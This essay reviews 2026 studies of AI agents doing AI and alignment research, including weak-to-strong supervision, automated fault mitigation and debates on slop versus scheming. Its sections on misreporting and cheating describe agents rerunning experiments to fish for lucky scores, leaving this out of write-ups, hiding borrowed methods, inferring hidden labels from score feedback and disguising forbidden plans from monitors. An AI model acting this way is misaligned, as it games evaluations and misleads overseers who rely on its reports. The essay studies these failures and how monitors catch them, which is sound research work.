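The tested model described each experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and debugged the code, ran it on a single graphics processor (GPU) and reported the results. The tested model then decided what the results meant and what to try next. Human experts worked through the same coding agent, so the comparison measured judgement rather than programming skill. But this setup also removed most of the model's opportunities to misreport, because it never had to say whether the code worked, and a monitoring AI checked each of the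 coding agent's reports.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. Every attempt could use up to 40 hours of GPU time. If the best expert attempt needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3 across the tasks, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multipliers varied so much from task to task that the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

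The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so they now reach a given result much sooner. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

The models also reached these results with known ideas. An AI reviewer rated the novelty of 540 of their submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this doesn't show that people would have been more inventive in the same 40 hours. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reported a similar result on different tasks, with only three of 252 solutions counted as novel after manual review. When those agents departed from standard techniques, they more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a new approach that worked.

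Much of alignment research has no score to improve. To see how much having a score mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt these versions and might have slowed down too.

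### Failing at the research itself

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents could invent a new way of training language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen.

The human method is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model a single score for each attempt, which contains little information about what went wrong. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), SDPO also lets the model learn from written feedback, such as the error message from a program that crashed.

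On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing baseline, but it made training slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of Sol's method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 did not improve on the baseline. The underlying model may be more capable than this result suggests, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

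Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training but still didn't match its results. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Coming up with the idea was therefore not the only difficulty.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions with no numerical score to improve. Each was the central question of an unpublished paper that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, running on Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and a separate GPU budget to write their own paper on each question. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

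One question, which was close to alignment research, concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for.

The researchers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute called the experiments in the personas paper "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. He also objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the other paper, said the agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow.

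The agents could do the engineering. They repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own. The work went wrong later, when those ideas failed in small tests and the agents needed to design better ones.

### Stopping early

Some of this looks like a lack of effort. Both agents left more than half of their model-use budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. The agent working on personas planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on one after five.

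The agents could also consult AI reviewers. Over about fifteen rounds, the review agent that came with the set-up never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

This resembles the early stopping that Greenblatt saw in Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Kirgis and colleagues instead suspect that the agents had a poor sense of how much they could do in the time. Their rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol gives this some support. Sol had the opposite problem with its budget. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and it too ended up with experiments too small to answer the question. With only two or three runs, it is hard to tell whether an agent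 is lazy or plans badly.

### Overstating the results

The clearest misreporting was in Epoch's test. When Sol and Fable 5 couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from one run to the next, so an agent that repeats a run and keeps the best result can make a useless method look useful. For example, if a method has no effect and its score varies around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the baseline on average.

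Repeating a run is good practice if the purpose is to measure how much results vary between runs. In *TasteVal*, the strongest human experts measured this variation first, then ignored any improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which looks like a lack of skill. Fable 5's repeats in Epoch's test are harder to excuse, because it described them in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training).

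Owen and Bye report that Epoch found the problem by reviewing the submissions and transcripts, and that the transcripts showed both models knew the repeats would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them.

Both write-ups also exaggerated how new their methods were. They described the mechanisms in detail even though these did little, and they barely acknowledged earlier work that the models had drawn on in their own reasoning. GPT-6 Astra later did much the same. It got the best score of any model by starting from a partial copy of SDPO but never disclosed this, although it had searched the provided code for "SDPO".

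According to Owen and Bye, none of the write-ups by Sol and Fable 5 was directly untrue, but they misled by leaving things out. The reports that Greenblatt complained about misled in the same way. Epoch couldn't tell whether Sol and Fable 5 were cheating on purpose, confused or behaving incoherently. Whatever the reason, a person has to check all of the work, which removes much of the benefit of having an AI do it.

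The agents that worked on the two unpublished questions were more honest. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no significant hiding or misrepresentation of results. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. In their final reports, however, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

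GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. It hid its repeated runs in Epoch's study, but in the other it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation. Epoch's agents had to beat a number, whereas an agent writing a paper could report that its idea had failed and still complete the task. This difference fits the view that pressure to score well produces misleading reports. But the two studies also used different software and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

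It also fits poorly with Greenblatt's expectation that misreporting will be worst where work is hardest to check, because the agents reported more honestly on the less checkable of these two tasks. This may be partly because they were told to double-check and knew that someone would review their papers by conference standards.

Jaffe and Sherburn found little cheating either. An AI auditor, whose findings they confirmed by hand, flagged none of the official submissions from the leading models. They attribute this partly to their prompts and task design, which left few opportunities to cheat.

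### Which failures the argument needs

The case for well-behaved AIs depends on failures that go unnoticed. Lack of skill alone doesn't cause such failures when competent reviewers read the work. Africa and Nguyen easily rejected the agents' papers, and a company whose agents failed this visibly would have to wait for better agents. Lack of effort is also fairly harmless if the agent is open about it. When the agents first submitted their papers, they reported that their own reviewer still recommended a weak rejection, and they listed what they would do with more time.

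The argument depends on evidence of misreporting, and Epoch's test provides an example from research. A reader of Sol's write-up could not have known about the repeated runs. Nguyen, by contrast, could see from the paper itself that the agent had tried only a few signals.

But skilled reviewers will not always be available. Nguyen and his co-authors had spent months on the same question, and Epoch could read the models' reasoning and compare their work with a human solution. If humans hand a new alignment question entirely to an AI, nobody will have spent months on it. Reviewers could then miss honest mistakes as easily as misleading reports, so stopping the misreporting would remove only part of the danger.

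### Small samples and newer models

These studies show that misreporting happens in research, but they can't show how often. Epoch compared its agents with a single human method. Kirgis and colleagues used two questions and five runs, including two pilots. Their reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. The team also discloses that some core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs. *TasteVal* is much larger, with six runs per model on each task, but it wasn't designed to study misreporting.

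The models have changed quickly too. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, has had at least two successors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) wrote in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The newest models still fall short on some ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

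There is some early evidence about whether newer models report more honestly. In November, the LessWrong user peralice ran Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). It cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Its answers looked so honest that peralice at first suspected the graders were wrong to flag them, but the numbers it reported using differed slightly from those in its code, and the differences mattered.

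On one of these tasks, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's audits, which found awareness of being tested.

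## Anthropic's two experiments with automated alignment researchers

In the outside tests, agents did best when they had a score to improve. In 2026 Anthropic ran two experiments that turned alignment problems into scores and had teams of Claude agents try to raise them. Some agents cheated in both experiments. The agents also found training methods that scored higher than human researchers' methods, and some of these still worked on tests the agents had never seen. This weakens the case that AIs need to behave well first, because if researchers can measure an outcome well enough, they may be able to get useful alignment work from an AI that only tries to raise its score.

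### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The April experiment dealt with a problem that will arise when AIs know more than the people who train them. People will then grade some answers wrongly, and an AI trained on those grades could learn to repeat the mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), an OpenAI paper that Jan Leike co-wrote, proposed a way to study this with existing models. The method, weak-to-strong supervision, uses a small model in place of the human. The small model labels a set of examples and gets some of them wrong. Researchers then train a larger model on those labels and see whether it outperforms the small one.

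A larger model can outperform the weaker model that labeled its training data because it often already has the information needed to answer correctly, and needs the labels only to learn what the task is. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80% when they added a training term that encouraged confident predictions. The approach worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

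The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

The weak score is the teacher's own score. The trained score is what the strong model achieves after learning from the teacher's labels, and the ceiling score is what it achieves after learning from correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model would get 80% right with correct labels. If it gets 65% right with the teacher's labels, the PGR is (65 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.25. The research group EleutherAI points out that a strong model that copied its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

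Calculating the ceiling requires correct labels, which Burns and colleagues acknowledge people won't have for tasks that only superhuman models can do. Researchers can therefore use PGR to develop a method on questions they can already answer, but not to test whether it works when they don't know the answers.

### Nine agents and two researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Leike, by then at Anthropic, was again a co-author. The teacher and the strong model were open models from the Qwen family, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters respectively. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

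Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated space where it could write and run code. The agents posted their findings on a shared forum and could download each other's programs. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the sandboxes. An agent could send predictions to a separate server any number of times, and the server returned a PGR each time.

Each agent also got a different and deliberately vague starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one prompt recommended tools for examining a model's inner workings, and another suggested changing how much weight each training example carried. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. They also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small, quick test before committing to a long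 experiment.

For comparison, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

The contest was unequal. Working around the clock, the two researchers could have put in only 336 hours between them. They were adjusting known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. The result shows how far a large automated search can get on this problem, but not that the agents would have done better than people who ran as many experiments.

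One of the agents' simple methods trained the strong model first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. It scored 0.68. Another method, which scored 0.75, used the strong model's internal representations to favour examples whose neighbours had the same label. Wen and colleagues call that idea "alien", but they could still follow it, and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if researchers reward agents only for results.

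### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the authors had predicted none of these methods. Some of these methods relied on patterns in the data. When the strong model was supposed to judge whether answers to a set of maths questions were correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On programming questions, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right. They also ran the programs against their own tests to see which were correct.

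Others exploited the scoring. Agents trained a method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result, and sometimes used it to train the next model. With a gap of 20 percentage points, as in the example above, each percentage point of accuracy gained by luck adds 0.05 to the PGR. Agents also worked out some of the hidden labels by changing their predictions and checking how the score changed.

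Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The researchers had the agents develop their methods on the chat task, which was harder to hack, and kept maths and programming for later tests. They also tried to patch the loopholes, but the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

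Researchers often test a method on data that differs from its training data, to check that it doesn't depend on a quirk of the training data. But in maths and programming, methods that exploited patterns in the data passed such tests, presumably because the new questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely different datasets.

Anthropic tested two methods from the chat task on maths and programming. The better one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on programming. That method relied on the strong model's unaided guesses, which were much worse for code.

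The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had scored 0.78, not the one that reached 0.97, although Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed in production. The method used the strong model's own preferences to correct the teacher's labels, and the preferences extracted from Sonnet 4's base model were too weak for that. One trial of one method is weak evidence about the others, but the result fits the researchers' wider observation that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular data and models they were working with.

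### Ten known faults and a score for each

The August experiment was closer to the routine work of making a model safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether agents could train known faults out of a model. They chose ten:

- sycophancy, or abandoning a correct answer to agree with the user
- jailbreaks, in which the model complies with a harmful request because someone has disguised it
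- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document
- deception, or stating under pressure something the model knows to be false
- hallucination, or making claims that a source doesn't support
- power-seeking
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Other agents had already surveyed the published methods, and the five began with that survey. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. As in April, the agents could see each other's results, and a leaderboard ranked every method.

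Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator worked out how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined these fractions using the geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes the corresponding root. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. A method that closes 40% on all three gets 40% either way. To score above zero, an agent's method had to improve the model on every benchmark, which is difficult to do by exploiting a quirk in one of them.

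In a separate trial, a team that worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

The researchers tried to design the experiment so that they didn't have to trust the agents. Agents submitted trained models instead of lists of predictions and never saw the test questions, which ruled out several of the tricks from April. The researchers also kept one more benchmark for each fault in files that the agents' user account could not open.

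Before training anything, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, without results. The system then froze the text so the agent couldn't change its explanation to suit the outcome. An AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a more capable model's answers. Another monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected papers that misdescribed the method or left out something important. In Epoch's test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had misled readers mainly by leaving things out of their write-ups. Chen and colleagues' agents had much less chance to do this, because a program measured the results and a monitor had already checked the description.

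### Side effects that the checks allowed

Training a model to be safer can make it less useful, so the evaluator tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

With only 200 or 300 questions in each test, the intervals were wide, and a score had to fall by more than about 11 to 13 points before the check would detect it. Instruction-following got worse under the winning method for all ten faults, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but it probably isn't chance that all ten scores fell. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Anthropic went further in its announcement, saying that the fixes worked "without degrading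 capabilities".

The paper's claims became more modest in revision. The August version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and the paper now refers to benchmarks chosen in advance. The new wording is fairer, because people chose the benchmarks and AI models graded some of the answers.

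### How far the fixes carried over

On the hidden benchmarks, the agents' best method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The fixes also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, so for some faults, even the best fix left much of the problem in place.

The researchers then tested the trained models with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another judges the worst thing the model does. The trained models behaved better for almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The agents hadn't been working towards this test, and the researchers hadn't used it to choose which methods to report, so it is the best evidence that the fixes changed the models' behaviour rather than just raising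 benchmark scores. However, Claude models did the research, monitored it and ran the audits, so a blind spot they share could have gone unnoticed at every stage.

Methods that did better on the benchmarks didn't always do better in the audit. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top therefore brought little or no extra safety by this measure. Chen and colleagues examined only four methods for each fault, so they can't tell whether the gains stopped or just slowed down.

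The researchers also ran two searches, each a week long, in which twelve agents worked on ten faults at once, in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. This time, they used Petri to score the models. The agents reduced all ten faults in both models. But a model can look safer simply by refusing more requests, so the researchers rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than it had before training.

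On a scale where 100 would mean that every fault was gone, the highest-scoring version of the smaller model reached 48 but failed the check for refusals. The best version that passed reached 22. Without that check, the researchers would have picked the version that scored 48.

In both week-long runs, the winning model barely passed the refusal check. The winning methods in the main experiment had lost nearly as much instruction-following ability as their check allowed. Searching for the highest score seems to push other measured qualities close to their allowed limits, so anything the researchers forget to measure is at risk.

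Anthropic's last test was the most relevant to the plan of using current AIs to align future ones. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap in the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had received its full alignment training, closed 72%.

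This is more encouraging than the attempt on Sonnet 4 in April. However, Sonnet 5 was working to raise its Petri score, so the audit was no longer an independent check. The result also covers only the ten faults, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

### The comparison with 28 safety researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

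Here too the people were at a disadvantage, because they submitted a written proposal and never saw a score, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault and kept the best. Choosing the best of many attempts inflates the agents' result, as repeated runs did in Epoch's test. If the scores of 150 equally good methods varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the highest would be about five points above the average. An idea also scored zero if it failed on just one benchmark or on the check for lost abilities. For three of the seven faults, every human idea scored zero. A researcher who could see the result might have fixed the problem and tried again.

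The announcement makes the difference look larger than it was. According to a caption, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Those two methods were very similar, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

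Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either, but as support for a division of labour in which people choose the measures, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150. The agents did not seem to need human ideas to start from, since thirty runs that began with a researcher's proposal did about as well as thirty that didn't. They also didn't need much originality. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a single published technique.

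### What the agents tried to get away with

After the runs, AI monitors read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning. They confirmed attempts to cheat in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The models in Epoch's test had done much the same.

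In ten cases, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark and tried to keep the monitor from noticing. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. One agent, considering examples that closely resembled a sycophancy benchmark, reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. These cases are rare but more worrying than the repeated runs. The agents knew the rule and planned how to present a breach of it, so lack of skill can't explain their behavior.

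None of the 39 is among the paper's reported results. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The count leaves out any cheating that the monitors missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent might tamper with the scoring itself.

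### Can good measurement replace good behaviour?

The August experiment is strong evidence that agents can still do useful alignment research when some of them misbehave. The researchers told their agents to raise a score, and some agents broke the rules to do it. The work was still useful because nobody had to rely on the agents' own reports of their results. A separate program tested each model, the best ones were tested again with hidden benchmarks and audits, and the researchers could discard the rest. A company with safeguards this good can use agents that behave badly in a small share of cases.

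This shows that automated alignment research can be useful before AIs behave well. It also gives companies a reason to automate the measurable part of the work now and free human researchers for the rest, as Wen and colleagues recommend.

But the measures took a lot of human judgement. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers by hand. They hid some tests, required progress on several benchmarks at once, and guarded against excessive refusals before the agents could exploit them. They could also learn from the April experiment, in which a capable team predicted none of the agents' hacks. Much of this effort would have been unnecessary if the agents had behaved well. Agents that reported their own shortcuts would also protect researchers from the ones they hadn't thought of.

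A mistake would also have done little harm. If a hack had gone unnoticed, the researchers would have wasted some computing time on a small model that nobody was going to release. A company that relied on the same methods to decide whether a powerful new model was safe would have much more to lose.

### Problems with measures and problems without

The objection holds only where a good measure exists. Alignment problems differ a great deal in this respect.

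| Problem | Can researchers measure success? |
|---|---|
| Faults that show up in a short conversation, such as sycophancy or compliance with jailbreaks | Yes, with several benchmarks and automated audits |
| Getting a strong model to use what it knows when its teacher is weaker | Only on questions whose answers people already have |
| Misbehaviour that appears only during days of independent work | In principle, but each test is slow and expensive |
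| Very rare failures | Barely, because there are too few cases to observe |
| Failures that first appear in the newest models | Not until someone has noticed them and built a test |
| Whether a model would still accept correction once it could refuse | No, because nobody can safely try it |
| Whether all the evidence together justifies releasing a model | No, this is a matter of judgement |

The ten faults in the August experiment belong in the top row. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also didn't test whether the fixes survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model might well go through. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places work like the April experiment at an early stage of automation, when people still make most of the important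 judgements.

Even where a measure is possible, slow feedback can be a problem. The agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train and the tests were short. If a fault appears only after days of work, an agent might make only a handful of attempts in the same time. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

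### Could agents build the missing measures?

Wen and colleagues argue that designing evaluations is now the main bottleneck in alignment research. Anthropic suggests one way agents might design them too. If agents found a method of weak-to-strong supervision that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train agents to judge vaguer questions, such as whether a research project is well planned. The agents would learn from people's imperfect judgements and end up judging better than those people.

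On maths and chat preferences, the researchers could tell that the method worked because they had the correct labels, which they needed for the ceiling score. For research plans they would have only the imperfect judgements, so they couldn't calculate a PGR. They would have to assume that a method that had worked on questions with known answers also worked on research plans. The results so far don't justify that assumption, since one of the two methods that Wen and colleagues transferred from the chat task failed on code.

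Chen and colleagues propose a forecaster for failures that nobody has seen yet. It would predict what will go wrong with a new model from how developers trained it, what it can do and what went wrong with earlier versions. Researchers could test the forecaster on past models, whose failures are already known. The weakness is that the new model might fail in a way that no earlier model did.

They also suggest having agents turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test. Researchers could check whether the test reliably provokes the behaviour and whether a model can tell it is being tested. Checking whether the test covers every important form of the failure would be harder. An agent trying to look successful could write a test that passed the first two checks but left out the difficult cases, much as Opus 4.5 had written narrow tests for its own code. Researchers could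 plant faults in a model to see whether the new test finds them, but they could only plant faults that somebody has already thought of.

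## False safety assessments from AIs that are not plotting

A safety test that leaves out the difficult cases can mislead a company even if the AI that wrote it meant no harm. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that errors like this are more likely to cause disaster than scheming is. He was criticising AI control, which looks for ways to use AIs safely even if they are trying to cause harm.

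### Slop or scheming?

Wentworth imagines a company whose AI is good enough to speed up research. The alignment team asks it how to make a superintelligence safe, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. The AI produces "slop", which looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The team can't test the answer on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, so it accepts the answer and the company goes ahead.

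A sycophantic AI might find clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. If researchers ask an AI to attack its own proposal, it might give them a reassuring reply with a fatal gap, because such a reply is easier to find than a real solution. The AI's answer could be wrong even if someone examined the AI and correctly concluded that it wasn't scheming.

Wentworth considers 2–20% a sensible range for the chance that an early AI schemes successfully, but thinks most of the danger comes from other sources. Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control research, replied that Wentworth had described the field's limits fairly. He still thought control deserved at least a fifth of all safety research, because stopping AIs from sabotaging research is valuable in so many scenarios. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they disagreed about how likely early scheming was and how hard it would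 be to fix, and that they had never debated either question fully. His case therefore rests on a plausible account of how companies behave, without an estimate of how often they would behave that way.

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Abram Demski found the story plausible. When he asked models for new mathematical proofs, they often assumed what they were meant to prove, and with each better model he took longer to find the hole. This evidence is now out of date, because AI has since disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous open problem. The new research organisation Resolution cited that result in June 2026 as a sign of progress. But a computer can't check whether an alignment plan will work, as it can check a formal proof.

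Safety researchers have often avoided work that makes AI more capable. Demski suggested that they make an exception for work on reducing slop, since both safety and capabilities researchers want AIs that correct their mistakes and know the limits of their knowledge. One commenter objected that an AI that produces slop is just an AI that doesn't work very well, so its ideas for improving itself would fail too. The commenter added that if safety researchers only needed a better AI, they could pause for six months and then resume work. Speeding up its arrival would also bring the dangers sooner.

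Demski had a good answer to the first point. Developers can quickly see whether a proposed change improves a model now, and discard it if it doesn't, but its long-term effects are harder to see quickly. Slop may therefore do little harm to capabilities research and a great deal to safety. His answer to the second point was weaker. He wanted early AIs to say "I don't know" instead of producing convincing nonsense, but conceded that this would help only if companies listened.

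Josh Clymer was more optimistic in *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025), where he argued that people can train AIs to do research they don't know how to do themselves. Graders wouldn't need to know the answers, because they would reward an agent for changing its mind when the evidence changed and for identifying important uncertainties. To limit bias, they would use questions on which they had no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Developers could then withhold everything published after 2020 and see whether the agents made the later discoveries themselves.

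Clymer accepted that this would fail if the agents were really after high scores or power. They would have to do their work "earnestly", as most people more or less do. If they did, he thought, relying on them would be no worse than relying on human researchers.

A reader replied that Clymer had misunderstood slop, which is bad work that is hard to tell from good work. Clymer answered that agents trained to look for subtle errors would find them, to the extent that human graders could identify them. He had no answer for errors that no grader can identify, which are the main concern of a paper from the UK AI Security Institute.

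### A chain of safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first AI researchers aren't scheming, and ask what could still go wrong. They describe a series of agents, each of which works with humans to make the next one safe. This work ends in a safety assessment, which gives the probability that the next agent is scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys that agent, which then joins the team that assesses its successor.

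The assessment must be calibrated as well as reassuring. If an assessor gives many models a 1% chance of being dangerous, about one in a hundred of those models should turn out to be dangerous. No company will build enough powerful models to check this by counting, so the estimate's reliability depends on the reasoning behind it.

The chain could break because an agent is scheming and sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe, though in that case everyone would at least know the research had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and focus on research that seems to have succeeded but contains a serious error nobody has noticed.

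They expect such errors on hard-to-check tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. If people tend to make the same mistake, asking more of them doesn't help much. One such task is deciding what a measurement shows. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models with planted faults. Somebody then has to judge how much the results reveal about the real system. Other such tasks are combining all the evidence into one estimate and deciding which research is worth doing.

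At first, humans would make most of these judgements, but agents would already make smaller ones in apparently routine work. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour chooses what to look for, which situations to create and how to present its findings. In Anthropic's August experiment, Chen and colleagues left their agents fewer such choices by fixing the benchmarks in advance.

Human scientists make serious errors too, and science usually corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Physicists could be wrong about this for decades without doing serious harm, but a company that wrongly believed its new AI was safe might not get a second chance. This argument is strong for systems that could do irreversible harm,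 but much weaker for today's experiments on small models, where researchers can find a mistake and try again.

### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

Clymer's comparison with human researchers holds only if reviewers can catch an AI's mistakes as easily as a person's. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this, partly because training selects for mistakes that reviewers miss.

For example, suppose 100 AI-written papers contain ten obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and ten subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers find ten errors and miss ten. Training then reduces each kind of error by the percentage that reviewers caught, so the next 100 papers contain one obvious error and nine subtle ones. Reviewers find an average of 1.8 of these and miss 8.2. They find 82% fewer errors than before, but miss only 18% fewer.

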